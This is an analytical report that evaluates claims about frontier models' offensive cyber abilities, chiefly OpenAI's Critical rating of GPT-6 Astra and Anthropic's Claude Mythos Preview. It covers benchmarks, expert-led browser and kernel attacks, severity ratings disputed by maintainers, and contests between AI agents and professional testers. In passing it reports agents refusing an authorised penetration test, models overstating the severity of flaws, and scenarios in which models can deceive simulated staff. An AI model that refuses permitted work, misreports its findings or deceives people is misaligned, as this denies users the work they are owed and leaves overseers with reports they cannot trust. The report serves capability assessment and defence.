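"Cannot rule out" means only that the evidence was too strong to place Astra safely below the threshold. OpenAI still responded by pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It was already tightening its security because in July, models in one of its cyber evaluations had compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

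On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but now judged its safeguards good enough and launched the model two days later. The company went from its first High-rated model, released in February, to its first Critical one in about seven months. That is fast, but nobody has measured how far apart the two thresholds are, so it does not give a rate of progress.

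OpenAI doesn't say which of the two conditions Astra meets. It explains briefly that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This is closest to the zero-day condition but looser, because it leaves out "all severity levels" and a person could help quite a lot without guiding each step.

### A perfect score, then 39%

OpenAI's launch announcement gives most of the benchmark scores, and the system card explains how the company obtained them:

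| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newly disclosed flaws in V8 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Run code through 869 known flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 past flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what 262 programs do without their source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
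| Sandbox Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 22 pieces of software | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

On ExploitBench, a model gets full credit for a flaw if it runs code of its choice in any of five attempts. Astra did this for all 41 flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But OpenAI suspected that memory of past flaws had inflated this score, so it built the newer set from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

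Astra's 39% on the newer set can't be compared directly with its 100%, because OpenAI appears to have averaged over attempts on the newer set instead of taking the best of five. The set has 20 flaws, so counting the flaws a model exploited would always give a multiple of 5%. That rules out 39.0%, 5.5% and 11.5% (another score OpenAI gives for Sol). All three would fit 200 attempts, with 78, 11 and 23 successes.

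That alone could account for much of the drop. If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw and its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.61⁵). The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are harder than others and OpenAI warns that some may not allow an attacker to run code. The new set also includes attacks on official releases of Chrome, while ExploitBench tests only V8. Contamination may have contributed to the perfect score, but the 61-point difference does not measure its effect.

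The new set is more useful for comparing Astra with Sol. The table's 5.5% understates Sol's ability, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, because the benchmark stopped each attempt after 300 turns. Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. By that score, Astra was about three and a half times as successful as Sol, rather than seven times. That is still a large improvement, and memory of old flaws cannot explain it. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, although its task was to exploit flaws that OpenAI had described.

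ExploitGym covers much more software. The version OpenAI used has 502 flaws in everyday programs, 186 in the Linux kernel and 181 in V8. Astra exploited roughly 105 more of these flaws than Sol, a gap of about five standard errors. If the highest achievable score is 65%, as Epoch AI estimates, Astra achieved about 65% of that maximum and Sol about 47%.

OpenAI kept ExploitGym offline and had an AI judge check that each exploit used the intended flaw. This check would catch a model that switched to another flaw it had memorized, as Astra did on one ExploitBench task. Some contamination may remain, because a model could still pass by using a memorized exploit for the intended flaw.

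SEC-Bench Pro is the only test in the table that is mainly about finding flaws. Astra scored just six points higher than Sol on it, but Sol's score was already high, which left little room for a larger gain. Sandbox Bench left more room, and all but one of its flaws were zero-days. Astra's ten successes to Sol's one are therefore better evidence that it had improved at finding flaws, though the test also requires exploiting them. SRE-Bench also suggests improvement, because its programs come from 19 privately written ones, and reading programs without source code is often part of the search for flaws.

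### Two attacks on current software

OpenAI's expert-led tests on a browser and an operating-system kernel are the most directly relevant to the zero-day condition, because Astra had to find the flaws itself, without ideas from the experts.

Astra succeeded against both, according to OpenAI's system card. It took 29 hours to break out of the browser and run code on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

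These results are impressive, but there are only two. OpenAI says it ran "several" such evaluations, but not how many targets Astra failed to break or how many attempts the successes took. The cost is also unknown. Up to 64 subagents worked in parallel, so the 41 hours on the browser could mean more than 2,600 hours of agent work. The operating-system attack starts from an account on the machine, so an intruder would first need another way in.

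The experts played a small role in the browser test. They noticed the protections were missing and gave Astra a new target, but an attacker could have named the official release as the target from the start. I would therefore not count their role as the kind of human help that the threshold excludes.

### Irregular's 226 challenges

Irregular's tests cover many more targets. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark built from phones, routers, databases and other real systems, with their normal defences in place. The model gets a starting position and a goal, such as reading a protected file, and must work out how to reach it. Nobody has planted a flaw, though some challenges use an old version of a program with a publicly known flaw. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, as in a CTF.

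Because nobody knows the solution beforehand, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. It considers such things as how complex the system is, how closely researchers have already examined it, how strong its defences are and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then sorts the challenges into four tiers. Irregular gives these results:

| Tier | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
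|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. This could be luck, because the published rates suggest that there are roughly 100 Medium and 80 Hard challenges, which would make Astra's nine-point difference little more than one standard error. But if the predictions were good, both models should have done clearly worse on Hard challenges. Sol's results were almost the same in all three lower tiers.

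People's sense of what makes a target difficult is therefore a poor guide to what a model will find difficult. This may be because a model can quickly read a large, complicated program that would take a person weeks. The predictions had some value, since Astra did much better on Easy challenges than on the rest. But the result is a reason for caution about time horizons, which also rank tasks by a human standard, the time an expert needs.

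The Elite tier has only seven challenges, too few to show much. A model able to solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about one time in twenty. Astra probably finds Elite challenges harder than Hard ones, because at its 39% success rate on Hard challenges, it would fail seven in a row only about 3% of the time. For Sol, seven failures would be unsurprising even if Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones.

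Overall, Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, but it would be difficult to turn this into a trend. Irregular warns that the same challenge gets easier as flaws and techniques become public, so comparing models fairly requires testing them on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Irregular used the same version for Astra and Sol but does not say when it tested each. If it tested Sol earlier, Astra may have had a slight advantage, though neither model could look up new disclosures because the tests had no public internet access.

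Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, which is closer to the whole-attack condition. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes private scenarios that draw on real incidents and take place in simulated organisations, some with monitoring tools and simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on average and Sol in 27%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and Sol solved six.

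The scores also allow a rough comparison with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed 29.2% of its runs in the data Epoch AI used in June. That is about the same as Sol's rate and about half of Astra's. The comparison assumes Irregular has not changed the benchmark much since then. The benchmark also has only ten scenarios, so one that happens to suit a model can add up to ten percentage points to its score.

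### "Hardened" and "fully hardened"

OpenAI reports that Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular reports that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These findings seem to conflict, unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened".

OpenAI's browser test appears to have used a harder target than Irregular's. For the challenge that produced its clearest browser result, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Astra ran code inside the browser, but Irregular notes that a real attacker would still have to get past the sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Astra did get past it, on the official release. Irregular's stricter-sounding phrase therefore does not explain the difference.

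The working conditions may explain more. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, web access, its highest reasoning effort and up to 64 subagents, and let it work for more than a day. Irregular did not allow public internet access, and in at least one of its phone challenges, the model had to work out how the software worked without the source code. Irregular does not say how long each run could last or how many tokens the model could use. If those limits were much tighter than OpenAI's, Astra could have failed on targets it would have broken under OpenAI's conditions.

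OpenAI and Irregular also measured success differently. OpenAI needed only one working attack on each product to report a success, whereas Irregular was summarising a large set of challenges, and most of the Medium and Hard ones remained unsolved. Astra may well be able to break some well-protected products while failing against most of them.

Outsiders cannot settle the question with what the companies have published. OpenAI withholds the product names, the detailed configurations and how the attacks worked, because some systems may still lack fixes. Irregular leaves out technical details for the same reason. It also doesn't define "fully hardened" or say which challenges it means. They may be the seven Elite ones, in which case its statement is based on very few attempts.

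The two reports are therefore compatible, but together they support a narrower claim than the threshold makes. Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some of the best-protected software in common use, with almost no human help. The threshold requires that it do so in "many" such systems, which no published test has shown. Irregular recorded 86 successes, but against easier targets, and OpenAI reported only two attacks on software this well protected.

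This does not make the rating a mistake, because a developer that waited for proof across many critical systems would have to run a Critical model without the safeguards in the meantime. Tests also tend to understate what a model can do. The later Zero Energy results added evidence on the whole-attack condition, which had less support than the other condition in September.

The rating applies to Astra without its normal restrictions. According to OpenAI, the launched version refuses to write even demonstration exploits. The company planned to give approved defenders a less restricted version.

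### Ratings since September

OpenAI has since rated three more models Critical. On 5 November it released one of them, a version of Astra tuned for security work, which it announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), citing the announcement, reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, six percentage points more than Astra. The model also wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software.

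GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. This is outside confirmation that the model is good at finding flaws. But all 81 are in one product, and the model demonstrated them without necessarily turning them into full attacks, so they add little evidence that it can break into many hardened systems.

The other two are GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both released on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports their Critical ratings from OpenAI's system card. OpenAI went from its first Critical model to a Critical model meant for everyday work in only eleven weeks. The framework has no level above Critical, so the ratings can no longer show whether each new model is more capable than the last.

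OpenAI does not rate other developers' models under its framework, so benchmark scores are a better basis for comparison. OpenAI's September announcement gives ExploitGym scores of 28.4% for Claude Mythos 5, 30.4% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. It gives no cyber scores for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sol and the two Mythos models scored within about two points of one another, and Astra scored 12 points higher than the best of them.

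The comparison may slightly favour OpenAI, which removed the benchmark's six-hour time limit for its own models, though OpenAI says this made little difference. The comparison also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It therefore shows that Astra was well ahead on exploit development when it came out, but not which company leads now.

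## Claude Mythos Preview judged by researchers and maintainers

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The statement appears in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched the company's programme for securing critical software.

Epoch AI's index suggests that Claude Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. No comparable index exists for finding flaws, so the debate has relied on the judgments of people who used the model or had to deal with its reports.

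### The review of 198 reports

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, reports that it found thousands of zero-days. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and another had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16. The FFmpeg flaw was probably hard to find, because developers test FFmpeg very heavily, and Anthropic says automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. A flaw's age alone doesn't show that it is hard to find, because perhaps nobody had looked closely at that code.

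Anthropic hired security professionals to check the model's reports before sending them to maintainers. In 198 reports, the professionals gave the flaw exactly the same severity as the model 89% of the time, and came within one level 98% of the time. The levels are low, medium, high and critical. (They describe a single flaw and have nothing to do with OpenAI's Critical rating, which describes a model.)

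With 198 reports, the 89% has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. A bigger problem is that the sample was not typical, because Anthropic sorted the findings and sent the most severe ones for review. High agreement is also easy to reach when most reports deserve the same rating. If 90% of the flaws were critical, for example, a model that called every flaw critical would be right 90% of the time. Reviewers also can't tell from the reports which flaws the model missed, which matters a great deal when comparing it with elite researchers.

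Later checks found less agreement. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, judged 90.6% of them to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical, so about three in ten of the real flaws deserved a lower rating.

Maintainers were harsher still. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports on 27 flaws with CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known vulnerabilities. The model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. Of the eight it had rated critical, only one kept that rating. Another dropped to low because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

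*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found the same pattern in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, about five months after the programme began. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

Garrity works for VulnCheck and the 27 cases come from Echo, and both companies sell security products. Still, their figures agree with each other, and Anthropic's own figures point in the same direction. The model seems to judge a flaw's severity from the code, but severity also depends on how people set up the software and what an attacker needs beforehand. In June, Epoch AI listed better severity ratings among the model's advantages over its predecessors. The ratings may be better, but they are far from reliable enough for maintainers to accept without checking.

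### Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and AWS

Mozilla has given one of the most favourable judgments. Its engineers used an early version of Mythos Preview on the Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. Similar work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Of the 271 vulnerabilities, 180 were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to daily.dev's *Behind the scenes hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Mozilla's later technical account.

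Epoch AI summarises Mozilla as saying that the model is as good as elite security researchers but found no entirely new classes of flaw. Mozilla's own wording is more cautious. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes it as saying that it had seen no bugs that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". This means that the best researchers could have found these flaws, but not that the model would find everything those researchers would.

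The twelvefold rise from 22 to 271 also had causes other than the change of model. Mozilla's engineers had built a pipeline that ran many searches in parallel, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* also credits "other AI models". But Mozilla may have used a weaker model than Glasswing participants received, if the "early version" it used was the checkpoint that Epoch AI found to be close to GPT-5.5.

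Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, made the boldest comparison with human work. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* states that frontier AI did a year's worth of penetration testing in less than three weeks, which is about 17 times as fast by the calendar. But hundreds of the company's engineers worked with the models during the assessment, so the figure doesn't show how much the AI did alone.

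The comparison isn't specific to Mythos Preview either. In May, Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* (2026) made the same comparison for "model-assisted analysis" and named models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company also used both developers' models to find 75 vulnerabilities in its own products, more than seven times its usual monthly number.

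Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used Claude Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considers the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. This comparison covers only false alarms and is with testers in general. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, called the model better than its predecessors. Epoch AI reports that the model helped AWS find further improvements in some of its best-tested code.

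All four organisations had access before the public did, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. AWS also offers the model to Glasswing participants through its cloud service. By August, Palo Alto Networks was selling a security service that used Mythos 5, according to its *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Cloudflare sells security too, but its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) does little to promote Mythos, since it warns developers against depending on a single model.

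These interests are more reason for caution about the adjectives used than about the bugs, because a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own products, and its engineers had to spend time fixing them. The more serious weakness is that none of the figures compares Mythos Preview with an earlier model on the same code and budget.

### One flaw in curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has about 176,000 lines of code and is part of almost every phone, car and television. Its lead maintainer, Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reports that Mythos Preview's first scan found only one vulnerability, of low severity.

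Stenberg was offered access to the model but never received it, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the results on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl security team accepted one. It judged three to be false alarms, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and one to be an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four rejected findings as false positives. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with almost no false alarms.

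Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was significantly better than other AI tools. Over the previous eight to ten months, those tools had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview added much less, and he concluded that the excitement about it was "primarily marketing". He still thinks all modern models are good at finding flaws and that projects which don't use them are leaving flaws for attackers to find.

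He also warns against reading too much into the result, because earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs and curl is only one project. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

By late May, the curl team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, only one of which came from the Mythos scan. Some of the others may have reached the team before the scan or been in newer code. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The scan therefore probably missed flaws that other researchers, many of them using AI, found soon afterwards. This counts against the claim that the model matches elite researchers, but it was only one scan, whereas Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD a thousand times.

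A larger test followed in November, when Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that Anthropic doesn't appear to disclose which model it uses, so this isn't necessarily a result for Mythos. The curl team's verdicts were:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
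| Completely wrong | 1 |

This helps explain how Anthropic can report that over 90% of its findings are valid while maintainers complain. In curl, 41 of the 45 findings (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by the project's standards. Those standards had recently become stricter, which lowered the 11% figure. On Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, "true positives" include flaws others had already reported and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they involve threats the project doesn't try to protect against. The model is good at finding errors in code but much less reliable at judging whether an attacker could exploit them.

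### Small models shown the right code

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE isolated the code containing flaws from Anthropic's announcement and showed it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

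The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open-weight model worked out the whole problem and another worked out most of it, but a third rated the code as robust. The models' rankings also changed from task to task, so AISLE concluded that no model is consistently best at security work.

Commenters in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that AISLE had already done the searching. Looking for flaws in one function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) is much easier for a model than searching a whole project. Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show that small models can find and exploit such flaws on their own.

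False alarms make the difference larger. After a reader asked about them, AISLE showed six models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 attempts, but in 12 of 18 they also reported a flaw in the repaired code. Only one model was right every time. A model that flagged two-thirds of sound code would be useless for searching, because in a project with 1,000 functions and one flaw, it would raise about 666 false alarms.

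That example overstates the problem, because repaired code looks much like the flawed version and is unusually easy to misjudge. But even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 50 false alarms for each real flaw. Most of the work of discovery is therefore deciding where to look and rejecting false leads, rather than recognizing flaws.

AISLE replies that good software around the model can do both jobs, and Anthropic's own method partly supports this. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigned each copy of the model a different file. So Mythos Preview didn't search whole projects in one go either, but it did have to choose the files, find the suspicious code in them and run the program to check whether the flaws were real.

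AISLE's record from before Mythos Preview is stronger evidence than its experiment. The company had been searching real software since mid-2025, using models from several developers. It lists more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* also reports that Niels Provos, a security engineer, reproduced Mythos-type findings with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Together, these results show that older models could make valuable discoveries with good software around them, but not that they would find as many flaws as Mythos Preview for the same effort.

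Anthropic largely accepts the first point. In its May update, it concedes that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but maintains that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The disagreement about discovery is therefore only about how much better Mythos Preview is at finding the most sophisticated vulnerabilities. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, posted the same day as the update, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had worried them most.

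The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticising Anthropic for withholding the details. The criticism of the secrecy is fair, even though Anthropic, like OpenAI, withholds details because some flaws still lack fixes. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that commits it to the details without revealing them, so that the findings can be checked later. But Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while the ledger showed 202.

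### Record disclosures and more spending

Companies' vulnerability disclosures have risen sharply. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity disclosures from 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Mantell and Stewart report around 1,500 in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

The timing suggests a connection with the model, but the count can't show how much better it is than earlier models. A simplified formula explains why:

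flaws found = spending × flaws found per dollar

A 3.5-fold rise in the number of flaws found would take only 75% more spending if the new model finds twice as many per dollar, but 3.5 times the spending if it is no better than the old one. Either increase is plausible, because Project Glasswing brought up to $100 million in credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added more. Carlini and colleagues' thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, so the Glasswing credits would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size.

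Many organisations also assigned more engineers to finding and fixing flaws after the announcement, and some used other models. Disclosure dates make it harder to tell which flaws were found after the announcement. The usual waiting period is 90 days, so a flaw disclosed in June may have been found in March, before the announcement, although some partners already had the model by then and companies can fix their own products faster.

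Anthropic's dashboard gives newer figures, though only for open-source software and for all Claude models together:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of reports more than tripled in just over five months, but maintainers had patched only about one in eight. Outside firms had reviewed less than 20% of the candidates. The number of reports and patches therefore depends largely on how many people are available to check candidates and fix flaws, and might hardly change at first even if models became twice as good at finding flaws.

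### The attack on HAWK

A result from cryptography compares Mythos Preview with experts more directly. HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message), was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had examined it for two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. Breaking a 128-bit key would take 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

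The attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The 60 hours are not comparable with the experts' two years, because the experts were not working on HAWK full time and the model could run many lines of work at once. Specialists had looked for weaknesses in this scheme and missed this one, so finding it is better evidence of elite ability than finding an old bug in code that few people may have read.

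The HAWK result is still only one success, with a researcher involved, and it would be less impressive if the model had failed to weaken many other schemes. HAWK's weakness was also in its mathematics, whereas most vulnerabilities are mistakes in how programmers wrote or configured software. The result shows that the model can find something experts missed, but it is little evidence of how thoroughly the model searches a large program.

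### Equal budgets on the same code

The test of vulnerability discovery that comes closest to being fair is Anthropic's own. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595, more than twice as many. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, and the other two models took complete control of none.

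The April jump appears to have been much greater in exploiting flaws than in finding them. In 250 attempts to exploit known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. The ratio of about 90 exaggerates the difference because Opus 4.6 started so close to zero.

The crash test is an imperfect measure of discovery because many crashes have no security importance, and causing one takes some of the same skill as writing an exploit. The models had equal numbers of runs, but Mythos Preview costs several times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so twice as many crashes per run could mean fewer crashes per dollar. The result also can't show a lead in months, because the two older models came out at about the same time and so don't give a trend.

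A better test would give several generations of models the same unfamiliar code, scaffold and budget. Maintainers would judge whether each reported flaw was real and how severe it was, without knowing which model had reported it. The testers could then plot confirmed flaws per dollar and false alarms against release date to see whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. Including human researchers would answer the separate question of whether the model matched them.

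Testers can estimate how many flaws a real program contains from the overlap between two independent searches. If one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 60 and they have 24 in common, the total is about 40 × 60 ÷ 24 = 100. The estimate is usually too low, because both searches tend to find the same easy flaws. But it would help show whether a search found little because it was weak or because the code had few flaws left, which the people arguing over curl could not tell.

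Mozilla could run a simpler version now by giving Opus 4.6 the Firefox code from just before the April fixes, with the same pipeline and budget it used for Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 found most of the 271 flaws, better tools and more spending would explain most of the rise. If it found only a few dozen, most of the rise would be due to the new model.

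## AI agents and human professionals on the same tasks

Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare compared AI models with human testers from their own experience. Giving people and AI systems the same targets, time and rules and scoring both is more reliable, but researchers rarely do this. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of AI security agents, found comparisons with people in only 12% of the papers it covered.

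A fair comparison needs skilled people as well as equal time, tools and targets. It also has to penalize false reports from either side, because someone must spend time checking each one. As with AISI's ranges, it also matters whether anyone defends the network.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) reports a test in which ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a large research university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000, a student-level account and a computer, and had up to ten hours of active work over four days. The agents used the same kind of computer. The researchers ran their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, for 16 hours but counted only the first ten.

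Each valid finding earned points for severity (1 to 8) and for technical complexity. A tester who showed that a flaw existed without exploiting it got fewer complexity points. Ordinary penetration tests favour flaws that are easy to exploit, so this scoring gave more weight to complexity than a client normally would.

| Place | Entrant | Score | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
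| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 90.0 | 8 of 8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| 13 | Lowest-placed professional | 25.4 | 3 of 3 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Three other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task. The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 ranked seventh when run in ARTEMIS and last when run in CyAgent, an older research scaffold.

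The study's two best-known results, second place and a cost of $18 an hour, come from different versions of ARTEMIS. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, 0.2 points ahead of the next professional. Neither cost includes pay for the researcher who watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it.

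False reports were the agents' clearest weakness. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 15 of 22 (68%) for the two versions of ARTEMIS. Invalid reports did not affect the scores. With a deduction of three points for each, the value of a medium-severity flaw, the better version of ARTEMIS would have dropped to third place with 89.2 points.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave control of a Windows machine, but ARTEMIS reported minor problems on the same system and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to keep investigating a finding. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so it had more trouble noticing these flaws than exploiting them.

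ARTEMIS also had advantages over the professionals. It could investigate up to eight leads at once, whereas one of the best professionals noted a promising server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers could not open it.

Five of the professionals had previously found critical vulnerabilities in published software, and one ran a penetration-testing firm. But none rated their overall hacking skill above 8 on a scale where 10 meant a global expert, so beating nine of them does not show that an AI agent can beat elite researchers.

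The starting conditions were not quite equal. The winner had studied the public part of the network before receiving a computer. ARTEMIS may also have had a head start, because Lin and colleagues describe designing a second version of the scaffold after comparing the first version's work with a leading professional's. If they ranked the second version, ARTEMIS had a practice run that none of the professionals had.

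The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the study did not test stealth. It was also too small for statistical tests. Still, the scoring formula had little effect on the second-place finish of the better version of ARTEMIS, which would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone.

### What the 2025 rankings rewarded

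The models in that study date from 2025, as do those behind several other well-known results. In March 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research ran AI tracks at two CTF contests with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions and sells security training. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the best AI team solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest and came 20th of 403 teams. In the second, which was larger and more varied, the best AI team solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th of 8,129.

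The best AI teams placed in the top 5% and top 10% of registered teams in the two contests. But more than half of the teams in each contest solved nothing, and many may never have tried. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the best AI teams placed in the top 13% and top 21%.

The first contest also suited the agents. Palisade chose only cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles that could run on the player's own computer, and aimed for a difficulty at which its earlier agent would solve about half. Speed broke ties, so four AI teams that each solved 19 challenges finished between 20th and 33rd. In the second contest, about two-thirds of the challenges required interaction with other machines. Palisade had not built its Claude Code agent for that, and it fell from 21st place to 2,496th. (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.)

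A harder contest gave a much less flattering result. At PlaidCTF in April 2025, Claude solved nothing despite many attempts, according to Anthropic.

XBOW, a security company, announced in June 2025 that its automated system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. HackerOne runs bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws in their products. Its leaderboard ranks people by reputation points, earned mainly through accepted reports. A system that can test many companies' websites at once can therefore collect points faster than a more skilled person who spends weeks on one difficult flaw. XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before submitting them, so the ranking did not measure how often the system raised false alarms without human review.

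The flaws were in real products and the companies had a reason to reject worthless reports, so the result still showed that an AI system could find many flaws that companies wanted to fix, though not that it was the best hacker in the United States.

### Forty testers and one agent

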